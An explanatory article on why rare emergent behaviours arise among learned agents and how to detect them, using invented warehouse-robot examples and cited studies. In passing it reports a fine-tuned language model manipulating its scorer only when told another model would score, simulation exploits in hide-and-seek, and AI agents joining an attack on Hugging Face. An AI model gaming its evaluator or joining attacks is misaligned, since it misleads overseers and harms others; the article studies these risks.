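# Rare emergent behaviours in learned multi-agent systems and how to detect them

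## What emergent behaviour is, and four ways in which it can be rare

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-makers, or agents, that act in the same environment, so each agent's results depend on what the others do. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles, driverless cars at a junction, and trading programs in a market. Engineers can write the rules for such agents by hand, but they often let the agents learn through reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores how things went, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Training several agents this way in a shared environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

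Agents that learn side by side sometimes do things together that no engineer asked for. They may divide a job in a way nobody thought of, or block one another in a doorway. Some of these behaviours appear every time the system runs, but others appear once in thousands of recorded interactions, so they are easy to miss before the system goes into use and hard to study afterwards.

### Agents, policies and episodes

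An agent learns a policy, a rule that maps its current observation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. π_i denotes the policy of agent i, and π = (π_1, …, π_N) denotes the joint policy of all N agents. An episode is one run of a simulated environment from its starting state to its end. The simulator draws the starting state from a distribution μ, which in a warehouse would cover the positions of the robots and the orders waiting for them. At every step, each agent picks an action based on its own, usually partial, observation. The N actions form the joint action, which determines, with some randomness, the next state and every agent's reward. Theorists call this set-up a Markov game.

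Chance can enter through the starting state, through the policies and through the environment's response, so a fixed joint policy produces a whole distribution of possible episodes. Any behaviour E that a person or a program can recognise in a record therefore has an event rate:

p = P(E occurs in an episode | π, μ)

The two symbols after the bar matter a good deal. Retrain the agents, or change where they start, and p becomes a different number.

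An agent needs other agents to interact with during training, and the easiest to supply are copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this approach, called self-play. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one shared policy drives up to 64 simulated cars in a scenario, with each car deciding for itself. At first the cars behave randomly and crash often. A training run is one complete training from one random seed, the number that fixes all the computer's "random" choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end in different behaviour.

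### What counts as emergent

Loosely, emergence means that a whole has some property because its parts interact. Vega and Nowzari (2025) point out in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that there is no consensus beyond that. Existing definitions pick out different things.

One approach starts from what the designer wanted. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that the designer has a goal for the whole system but must break it up into goals for single agents, which see only their own surroundings. Something can get lost on the way. They write F for a test that behaviour either passes or fails, and call a property emergent when

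F(π) ≠ F(π_1) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

Under this definition, behaviour is emergent when checking the agents together gives a different verdict from checking them one at a time. The paper's clearest case has two agents in two rooms joined by a single doorway, each with a target in the other's room. Each agent learns alone to take the shortest path, and this works well when it is alone. When the two are put together, they are equally far from the door, so they arrive at the same moment and stand there until the simulator stops the episode after 30 steps. This deadlock is not rare, because the trained agents always take their most probable action and so reach the same deadlock every time they begin from the same start.

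Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define emergent behaviour without reference to the designer. They call a behaviour emergent if a system of interacting parts exhibits it and no part does when viewed individually. For example, a termite colony builds a mound, which a single termite may be unable to do. They set aside skills that one agent picks up because others are around, such as tool use in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. They also set aside the unrelated usage in which a language model's ability is "emergent" because smaller models lack it.

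Can one measure whether the whole has something the parts lack? Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose to do it with information theory. For two agents with behaviour X_1 and X_2 and an outcome Y, the information that the agents carry about the outcome splits into four parts:

I(X_1, X_2; Y) = redundant + unique to X_1 + unique to X_2 + synergistic

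Synergistic information is information you can get only by observing both agents together. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin and the outcome is 1 when the coins differ. You need to see both coins to predict the outcome better than chance. Riedl and Rosas count a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task. They recount an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed whole numbers whose sum had to match a hidden target, and were told only whether the sum was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy, but performance improved only where the agents also aligned on the common target.

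This is a reasonable test of whether a group is more than a collection of individuals, but it suits frequent behaviour better than rare behaviour. If an event happens in 1 session of 10,000, whether it occurs in a given session has an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits. An average over sessions cannot contain more information about the event than that, and in most data sets such a small amount would be indistinguishable from estimation error.

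The remaining approach makes emergence depend on the observer. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with three conditions: a designer describes the local interactions in one language; an observer who knows the design describes the running system in another; and the link between the two is so far from obvious that the observer is surprised. They acknowledge that the result depends on who the observer is. Simulated birds that flock by three simple steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer pass, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. Vega and Nowzari also think emergence is ultimately subjective and depends on what the observer perceives and already knows. By contrast, *Ten Questions about Emergence* suggests that defining the term probably requires neither surprise nor an observer.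 Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, looks for an objective basis in computational irreducibility, which means that there is no faster way to work out a system's outcome than to run it step by step.

We can look for rare events without settling most of this dispute, but we need a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Although Vega and Nowzari stress the role of the observer, they supply the form of such a test. They reduce the recorded trajectories to a few measurable markers, such as average speed, and say that a group behaviour is present when the markers fall in a stated range. People still choose the markers and the range, but once they have, anyone can check whether an episode contains the behaviour and count the episodes that do.

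A workable definition of an emergent behaviour is a joint behaviour (a pattern in what several agents do together) that arises from learning and interaction and that nobody specified. The definition leaves out surprise because a reviewer who has seen five deadlocks will not be surprised by the sixth, but still has to count it.

This definition does not imply rarity either. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) studies teams of pursuers whose learned strategies led one member to make a disproportionate share of the captures. The rewards are unevenly distributed over many episodes, so researchers can detect the behaviour without finding an unusual episode.

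### Four robots and a corridor

An invented example makes rarity concrete. Four robots learn to fetch goods in a warehouse with one narrow corridor. At the busiest moment of an episode each robot is in the corridor with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Two robots are there together in 0.1536 of episodes, three in 0.0256, and all four in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016. When all four are there, they usually sort themselves out, but in 1 case of 16 they jam: no robot moves again before the episode ends. The event rate is then

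p = 0.0016 × 1/16 = 0.0001

or 1 episode in 10,000. The state with all four robots in the corridor is a precursor situation, a state from which the event becomes much more likely. Here it raises the probability of a jam from 0.0001 to 0.0625, a factor of 625.

The example treats the robots' positions as independent to simplify the arithmetic. Real robots would react to one another, so their positions would be correlated. But the example is right that we can learn little about joint behaviour from a single robot's record. Each robot is in the corridor at the busy moment in one episode of five, and robots normally stand still for a while when something is in front of them. We can tell that each robot is waiting for another only by comparing all four records.

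### Four kinds of rarity

The jam is rare per episode under fixed policies. After training, the policies no longer change, and each episode independently has the same small chance of a jam. The rate should therefore be measured per episode or by some other unit of exposure. For human drivers that unit is distance, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* quotes figures ranging from one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Even with an agreed unit, the rate depends on where people drive and what counts as a crash.

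A behaviour can also be common in a few training runs and absent from all the rest. Its rarity then has to be measured across runs, and the number of episodes hardly matters. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) reports how many of ten training seeds produced policies that, with learning switched off, "travel coherently". Ten runs is a small sample, and many experiments keep fewer. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), the researchers trained an agent from five seeds for each of five kitchen layouts, kept the seed with the highest average return, and paired it with 24 unfamiliar partners for 20 episodes each, making 2,400 episodes in total. This design is sensible for studying how partners affect the agent. It is poorly suited to finding a quirk that develops in one training run in fifty, because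 the episodes cover only one run per layout, chosen because it did well.

Behaviour can also be rare because it appears only with certain partners or in certain environments. This is a concern with self-play, since the agent has practised almost entirely with copies of itself. The driving policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating, a weakness that can go unnoticed while those vehicles do cooperate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Policies trained on 1,000 maps without human data had a collision rate of 10.1% in one kind of simulated traffic and 12.2% in another.

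Policies do not always come to depend on their training partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested for private conventions by cross-play, pairing policies from training runs with five different seeds, and found no sign of fragile conventions. A proposed explanation is that every run started from a policy that imitated human driving, and training penalised departures from that policy.

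This kind of rarity has to be measured separately for each partner or environment, and the number of different partners or environments is itself a denominator. Altmann and colleagues placed coins at random in 20 layouts and found that in 15 of them one agent trailed uselessly behind the other. Because their trained agents act deterministically, repeating one layout a thousand times would have added nothing. Pooling results across partners can also hide differences between them. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on documents about how such models can be manipulated, then had it write film reviews for the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another language model would do the scoring, and never when told that a human would. If the trials were split equally between the two conditions, the pooled rate would be 2%, which is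 wrong for both.

The corridor shows how one pooled figure can hide different problems. Suppose, still inventing, that engineers train the robots 100 times and record 1,000 episodes from each run. They find ten jams in 100,000 episodes, exactly 1 in 10,000. At least three different situations fit:

| What is true (invented) | Where the ten jams lie | Jam rate that a warehouse faces |
|---|---|---|
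| All runs are alike | Scattered over the runs | 1 in 10,000 |
| One run has learned a bad habit | All in that run's 1,000 episodes | 1 in 100 with that run, none with the other 99 |
| An older robot model takes part in 1% of episodes and confuses the rest | All in those 1,000 episodes | 1 in 100 with the older model present, otherwise none |

The remedies also differ. An engineer can discard a bad run or withdraw the old robot, but if every run produces a jam, they have to change the training or the corridor.

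Finally, a behaviour can be rare in the sense that someone sees it once and nobody reproduces it. Suppose that in one log from the same invented warehouse, the four robots circle an empty shelf until time runs out, and the operator has since retrained the robots and overwritten the old policies. This is a one-off event, meaning that it was seen once in the sessions examined, whatever its true rate. The denominator should be every session in which someone would have noticed the circling had it occurred. That includes sessions people skimmed and discarded and excludes those nobody opened, but few teams keep track of either. Attempts to reproduce the event need a separate count, and a failed attempt is informative only if it used the same policies under similar conditions. The circling might be a 1-in-10,000 event that happened to occur early, a habit the robots learned in a discarded training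 run, a response to one odd layout, or a fault in the logging.

### Groups of language-model agents

All of this applies to language-model agents that developers train by reinforcement learning and deploy in groups, even when only one agent in the group learns. *E3-Orch* (2026), for instance, trains an orchestrator, which plans the work and assigns it to other agents. Those agents stay frozen and count as part of the orchestrator's environment. A session here means the joined transcripts of all the agents that shared an environment, so an event's rate per session can differ from its rate per transcript. If each session involves 100 agents, one event in 10,000 transcripts is one event in 100 sessions.

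These sessions can be very long. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI reports that the trained orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model starts up to 100 subagents and coordinates up to 1,500 steps, and it gives figures of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the deployed K2.6. Ten thousand sessions at the K2.5 maximum would total 15 million steps. A simple gridworld episode, like the doorway one, ends after a few dozen steps. Hammond and colleagues write that exploratory studies of large groups are so difficult partly because running many model instances is expensive and partly because it is hard to build test environments that are realistic enough.

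Repeating a session is also harder. A well-built simulator can replay an episode exactly, or with one thing changed, given the stored policies and the same starting state and random seed. In an agent swarm, as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, the orchestrator creates its subagents during the task and gives each one a role, an underlying model, tools and instructions. A second attempt at the same task may therefore involve different agents, and a different number of them. If the agents used live websites or shared files, those may have changed since, in which case the original starting state is lost unless someone saved it.

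## Why interaction between learned agents produces rare events

A joint event can be rare because it needs several things to happen at once, or because it starts from a situation that training rarely covered. It can also depend on which partners the agents have, on which of several solutions a training run reached, or on one agent's action triggering the rest. These causes overlap. For example, a jam may need four robots in one place, a situation they rarely encountered in training, and a partner that behaves differently.

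### Several conditions must coincide

Each condition for the invented corridor jam is unremarkable by itself. The jam happens in only 1 episode in 10,000 because the conditions are independent, so their probabilities multiply (0.2 for each of the four robots and 1/16 for the bad sequence of moves). Requiring another independent condition that holds in a tenth of episodes, such as a low battery, would reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. A system with many parts has so many such combinations that engineers can test every part and never see most of them.

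The plain product is right only under independence. In general, each factor has to be the probability of a condition given all the conditions before it. Suppose that the warehouse runs on a shared schedule, which sends all four robots into the corridor together in 20% of episodes and keeps them all out in the rest. Each robot is still in the corridor in one episode of five, so its own record looks the same as before. But once one robot is there, the other three are certain to be there too:

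0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/16 = 0.0125

The jam rate is now 1 in 80, which is 125 times the estimate that assumed independence. A much weaker link also does damage. If the schedule governs a share c of episodes and the robots move independently in the others, the rate is

p = (0.2c + 0.0016(1 − c)) / 16

| Episodes under the shared schedule (invented) | Jam rate | Multiple of the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
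| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | about 1 in 4,500 | 2.2 |
| 10% | about 1 in 750 | 13 |
| All | 1 in 80 | 125 |

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two robots' presence in the corridor. A correlation of 0.01 therefore more than doubles the jam rate, but an engineer who watched only one pair of robots would need about 40,000 episodes to distinguish that correlation from zero.

Learned agents often behave in correlated ways. After self-play they may all run the same network, so an input that makes one misjudge a situation will also mislead others that see something similar. They may also respond to a common trigger, such as a price or a broadcast message.

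For language models, researchers have measured how strong the link can be. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to two-choice questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

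N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, the ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding copies cannot raise this figure above 1/0.70, or 1.43. At the 44% error rate that the researchers used for comparison, ten agents with independent errors would all be wrong on about 1 question in 3,700. Instead, the results clustered at the two extremes, with all ten agents right or all ten wrong. Training on human preferences explains some of this clustering. In one family of models, that step alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The market price, which all the agents could see, does not explain the clustering, because copies that answered in separate runs had almost the same correlation (0.68 on average over four models). The questions came from a set built around popular misconceptions, which may inflate all these figures.

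Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Pairs of accurate models agreed on errors more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is.

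*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a reasonable objection to some of this work, which is that two models will agree more than the product formula predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even when nothing else connects them. This matters for attributing the agreement to shared training, but much less for estimating how often all the models fail together, because a hard question is itself a common trigger. The objection does suggest a better calculation, which is to estimate failure rates separately for easy and hard cases and multiply only within each group.

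Dependence can also make an event rarer. If the robots learned to stay out of an occupied corridor, four of them would almost never meet there, and the estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be too high. But when agents share weights, schedules or inputs, an estimate that assumes the agents are independent can easily be too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### Training barely covered the situation

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour in the states that agents visit. In the common policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, a state s influences the update in proportion to d(s), the frequency with which the current policy reaches it. If d(s) is zero, two policies that differ only in s earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The network will still produce an action in s, based on what it learned in other states, but that action may not be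 sensible.

Rarely visited states have a milder version of the same problem. In 10,000 training episodes, the invented robots would meet in a full corridor about 16 times and jam about once. As they get better at avoiding the corridor, they get even less practice at dealing with a full one.

Some board games are well suited to looking for this effect because a perfect solver can grade every move. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained agents on Connect Four in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing itself and uses its network to guide a search through possible continuations. The agent chose a best move 78.5% of the time in 60 games against itself, but only 58.9% of the time in 56 positions reached by random legal moves. Adding the solver's answers to the training shrank the gap from about 20 percentage points to 8.

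This fits the explanation but does not prove it. With so few positions, the 58.9% could easily be off by 13 points, and random positions may be harder. The agent also tended to make its first mistake within the first two moves of its own games, in positions it must have seen constantly. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) provides evidence from training. AlphaZero starts every practice game from the opening position, so the researchers tried a variant that starts from positions throughout the game. The variant predicted the outcomes of positions more accurately than AlphaZero.

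Competition between learned agents can leave weaknesses uncorrected. Each agent gains by finding positions that its opponent plays badly, and an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice the opponent is a copy with the same blind spots. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) found Go positions in which very strong agents, when limited to a short search, made mistakes that amateurs could recognise, although the researchers could not systematically steer a game into them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) went further by training opponents specifically against KataGo, a program that beats professionals. These opponents beat KataGo yet lost to most amateurs, so they must have won by reaching positions it handled badly rather than by playing well in general. TiZero, which plays simulated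 football, also fails in situations that ordinary matches seldom produce.

Even a flaw in a familiar position may go unnoticed. Grupen found faults in AlphaZero's networks that its search hides, so the moves it plays can look sound even when the networks' predictions are flawed.

In the two toy environments that Altmann and colleagues built, each agent trains without the other, so it gets no practice at interacting. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target, and it observes only its own position and that of its nearest target. The results are the deadlock at the doorway and the chase in the coin game. In the chase, one agent starts equally far from two coins. If it heads for the coin that the other agent will reach first, it arrives too late, does the same with the next coin, and keeps following the other agent without collecting anything.

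Agents that planned their routes without any learning had the same problems, so the cause is a task description that leaves out the other agent, rather than learning itself. Changing that description fixed both problems. When learning agents in the coin game treated a coin as further away if the other agent stood in their path, they split the coins between them and finished at least four steps sooner on average. In the doorway game, requiring one agent to take a detour let both reach their targets in 13 steps.

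Whether these agents block the door depends only on their starting positions, so a failure that happens every time they start at equal distances from it can look rare. If a warehouse placed its robots at random, equal distances might come up in one layout out of hundreds, and deadlocks would be just as rare in the log.

### Agents learn to fit particular partners

When several conventions would work equally well, agents that train together can settle on an arbitrary one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example in which two players must pick the same card out of five without communicating. A pair trained by self-play can settle on, say, the third card and succeed every time. If separately trained pairs each settled on a card at random, two players from different pairs would match only one time in five.

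A method called other-play tries to prevent this by training agents not to rely on arbitrary labels. In the card game, this leaves them with no signal to coordinate on. The paper proposes letting each agent observe where its partner's attention is directed, much as people might follow each other's gaze until they settle on a card. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) keeps the training partner but varies its habits by penalising it for entering certain states. This forces the partner to solve the task in unusual ways, and the main agent is trained to work with that behaviour.

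A mismatch over cards would show up immediately, but two groups of agents may differ in only a few of the many situations their conventions cover, which can make failures rare. Suppose the invented warehouse buys two new robots to work with two old ones. Both generations keep to the right and slow down at corners. In a full corridor, however, the old robots let northbound traffic go first, while the new ones let southbound traffic go first. An old robot heading south then waits for a new robot heading north, which is waiting for it. The two generations could work together for thousands of episodes before anyone noticed the mismatch.

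### Training runs can settle on different solutions

A set of policies is in equilibrium when no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. Many tasks have several equilibria. For example, robots can give way to the robot on their left or to the one on their right, and either rule works if every robot follows it. The rule they learn may depend on a few early encounters, which depend on the random seed.

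Researchers can watch such a choice develop in experiments with language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly drew random pairs from a group of 24 agents and asked each agent to name a letter from a list of ten. Agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not, and could see a record of their last five encounters. The whole group came to use one letter, which varied between runs, though some letters won more often than others.

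A version with two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. It almost always repeated its letter after a match (99.4% of cases) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). By the third encounter, M's share had reached 56.3%, and further encounters reinforced the lead. The group's preference for M could not have been predicted from a single agent's first choice.

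The experiment involves no training, since the agents' behaviour changes through their memories rather than through updates to a network. It shows how chance can decide between equilibria, but it cannot be used to estimate how often training runs end in an unusual one. Neither can the doorway experiment, because training converged for only six of its ten seeds and the six successful policies all behaved alike.

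Conditions such as crowding can matter as much as the seed. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) used Q-learning to train agents to reach a single goal on square grids. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 seeds for each. A combination scored well if all the agents reached the goal in most test episodes.

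The agents' behaviour fell into three regimes. On small, sparse grids they coordinated reliably. On large or crowded grids they jammed, and success fell almost to zero. In between, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered. For example, coordination improved steadily with 16 agents on a 16 by 16 grid, but kept collapsing with 18 agents on a 24 by 24 grid.

Yamaguchi traces the instability to the way each agent's surroundings change as the others learn. For agent i, the chance that action a_i leads from state s to state s′ is

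P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) · Π π_j(a_j | s)

where a_−i stands for the other agents' actions, the sum runs over all their combinations, and the product runs over all the other agents. Their policies π_j are part of the formula. Whenever they learn something, agent i faces a slightly different environment, and what it learned earlier may no longer be true.

The experiment doesn't show whether a small change in density can move the system from one regime to another, because each density tested was double the one before. The borders between regimes also depend partly on how they are defined, since Yamaguchi set the thresholds at the 60th percentile of the measured values. The agents are less independent than the title suggests, because they share one network and differ only in an identity number that each receives as input. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers, the three regimes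 disappeared. Still, *Optimal coordination of resources* (2023) found similar regimes in a different set-up. Varying how quickly Q-learning agents learn and how much they value future rewards produced well-coordinated, partly coordinated and badly coordinated regions.

An event's rate therefore depends on crowding as well as on the agents' policies. If the invented warehouse doubled its fleet from four robots to eight, and each was still in the corridor 20% of the time, four or more would meet there in 5.6% of episodes instead of 0.16%. If such meetings still jammed one time in 16, the jam rate would rise to about 1 in 280 episodes. It would be higher still if the robots learned worse habits in the crowd.

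### One agent's act can set off the others

Agents respond to what other agents do, so a single mistake can grow. Suppose that whenever an invented robot stops unexpectedly, this makes R other robots stop on average, and each of those has the same effect in turn. If R is below 1, the expected number of stopped robots in a large fleet is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives 2 robots for R = 0.5 and 10 for R = 0.9. Once R reaches 1, only the size of the fleet limits the number. A modest change in how closely robots follow one another can therefore cause stops that are frequent and usually harmless to occasionally bring the fleet to a standstill. The rate of standstills is the rate of first stops multiplied by the chance that a stop spreads through the fleet.

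Ashery and colleagues tested how many agents it takes to overturn a settled convention. They placed agents that always named one letter in groups that had long agreed on the other. If there were too few of these committed agents, the majority kept its letter, but above a threshold everyone switched. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

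These agents never gave up, so they are a harsher test than a single accidental error. Other groups perform quite well despite a bad member. When Begin and colleagues had ten agents debate their answers and instructed one to mislead the rest, the group answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for an agent working alone. With nine misleading agents, accuracy fell to 44.0%. Outside the laboratory, spread can involve far more agents, as when about 700 AI agents joined the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

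### Large groups make rare encounters likely

Suppose that any two agents have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad interaction during a session. With four agents there are six pairs, and the event will hardly ever occur. But N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents form 499,500. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one bad interaction is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^499,500 ≈ 0.39

or 39% per session. For 100 agents, it would be about 0.5%. Ten times as many agents make about a hundred times as many pairs.

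The calculation assumes that every agent meets every other. That may be true on a shared message board, but robots in a warehouse mostly meet their neighbours, so the calculation should count only the pairs that interact. The independence assumption matters less here than it did in the corridor. However the pairs depend on each other, the expected number of bad interactions is 0.4995 per session, and the chance of at least one cannot exceed 49.95%. If one faulty agent causes most of the bad interactions, they will be concentrated in fewer sessions. The 39% would then be too high, but the affected sessions would each contain many bad interactions.

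### Many emergent behaviours are regular

The same naming experiments are good evidence that emergence need not be rare. Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and groups from all four came to share a convention. Groups from three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, and groups still reached consensus with 200 members or with 26 letters to choose from. Jams are also routine in Yamaguchi's crowded grids.

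Stable patterns are likely when agents repeatedly face the same kind of encounter, get higher rewards when they coordinate, and tend to repeat what worked. Each encounter then pushes the group further in the same direction. One-off events are more likely when the situation seldom arises, when it hardly affects the agents' rewards during training, or when their partners keep changing. Both can occur in one system. For example, a group of agents trying to agree on a name may reach agreement in every run, settle on an unusual letter in only a few, and later lose the convention because one member keeps using a different letter.

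These experiments cannot show what share of emergent behaviours are one-off, because Ashery and colleagues and Yamaguchi chose to study phenomena that recur. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. It concludes that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, and 16 of the accounts had never been published before, which suggests that many others remain untold. But a collection of surprises cannot give the rate at which they occur, because it leaves out all the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even for single agents there is often no consensus on how to measure the frequency of failures.

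The share of emergent behaviours seen only once would also depend on how many episodes researchers observed. A jam that occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes will probably appear once or not at all in 10,000 episodes, and about 100 times in a million. A researcher who reported that a third of emergent behaviours were one-off events would also have to report how many episodes were observed and how they decided whether two events were the same behaviour.

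## What average scores conceal

Researchers usually judge trained agents by their return, the total reward they collect in an episode, averaged over many episodes and often over training runs and tasks. A rare event may barely affect this average because ordinary episodes far outnumber those in which it occurs, or because it doesn't change the reward. It can also lie in how the agents' actions combine, while each agent's own figures look normal.

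### One bad episode in ten thousand

Suppose that a jam costs the invented warehouse robots 100 points. It happens in 1 episode of 10,000, so it lowers the mean return by

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 points

Returns also vary for ordinary reasons, such as how far apart the ordered goods are. If their standard deviation is 10, the mean of 10,000 episodes has a standard error (the typical gap between a sample mean and the true mean) of

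10 / √10,000 = 0.1 points

This is ten times the effect of the jams. The engineers would need a million episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.01, and by then they would have recorded about 100 jams. The standard deviation would not reveal the jams either, since they raise it only from 10 to 10.05. But a jammed episode scores about ten standard deviations below the mean, so anyone looking through the individual returns would notice it.

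The average is still the right number for some decisions. If 100 points is the right penalty for a jam, a new version of the robots that earns 0.5 points more in ordinary episodes but jams ten times as often is better by 0.41 points per episode. But the engineers could not tell from the average that jams exist, and 100 points may be a poor estimate of the harm from a jam that a person has to walk into the corridor to clear.

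### Behaviour that the reward does not track

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them so that the other team could not move them. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost a point when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps, and they lost 10 points if they strayed too far from the play area.

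The agents learned by self-play. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Within another 10 million episodes, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything.

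By 380 million episodes, seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the team called box surfing. The researchers had expected the previous stage to be the last. Box surfing worked because agents could move themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, a stage that Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates to 458 million games.

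The agents also exploited other flaws in the simulation. Some hiders ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes. Inverse reports that agents removed ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles. According to OpenAI's list of surprises, relayed by Packt Hub, seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp. The list also says that when nothing penalised leaving the play area, hiders learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run with it endlessly. It gives no count, so the rate is unknown. Box surfing, however, became a regular strategy, so the experiment is better evidence about the limits of reward than about one-off events.

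In hide-and-seek, one team's gain was the other's loss, so a flat reward curve could mean that both teams had stopped learning or that both were improving at the same pace. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop box surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Someone who watched only the curve might have concluded that the hiders had found no defence. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) cite hide-and-seek as a case where behaviour changed substantially while the reward curve stayed smooth. In a simpler task of their own, they found two training runs with similar returns but different behaviour.

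Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report that they found exploits by inspecting trajectories, the step-by-step records of what agents did. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When agents learned to build shelters, movement and locking clearly increased during the preparation phase. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly. That would hardly have led anyone to guess what the seekers were doing, although it could help date the behaviour once someone had seen it. Ratings such as the Elo system used in chess would have shown whether new agents beat older ones, but not whether they did so with a new strategy or a more polished old one.

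The researchers also found that with random walls, all six stages appeared even with one agent per team, but without walls such teams reached only two. They then gave the trained agents five separate tests. On three, these agents did better than agents trained from scratch or trained to explore. In a shelter-building test, however, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, but ended with the same reward. OpenAI notes that anyone who had watched the agents' games would know they could move objects precisely enough to build shelters, so a test score can fail to reflect an ability that is obvious from watching.

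In one variant of the game, seekers gained points only by collecting food, and hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. Both strategies keep the seekers from the food and can earn the same reward, so the return alone cannot show which one the hiders learned.

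### Normal figures for every agent

In hide-and-seek and many other team games, all members of a team receive the same reward, so an agent that does nothing scores as well as the teammates who do its work. Grupen studied such "lazy agents". Separate figures for each agent would reveal lazy agents, but they would not reveal every joint failure.

Suppose that the invented robots work in episodes of 200 steps and that each normally stands still for 40 of them. In one episode they move freely until step 160 and then jam. Each robot has again stood still for 40 steps, which is exactly average. But if robots normally pause independently, all four stand still together for only

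200 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32 steps

per episode, against 40 in the jam. The engineers can catch this jam with a single count, provided that they compute it from all four records at once.

Joint counts can also reveal a hidden link before it causes much trouble. All four robots should meet in the corridor in about 16 of 10,000 episodes if they act independently, or in about 36 if the shared schedule from the earlier example governs 1% of episodes. That difference is five standard deviations. The correlation between one pair of robots in the same episodes would typically be only one standard error above zero, too little to notice.

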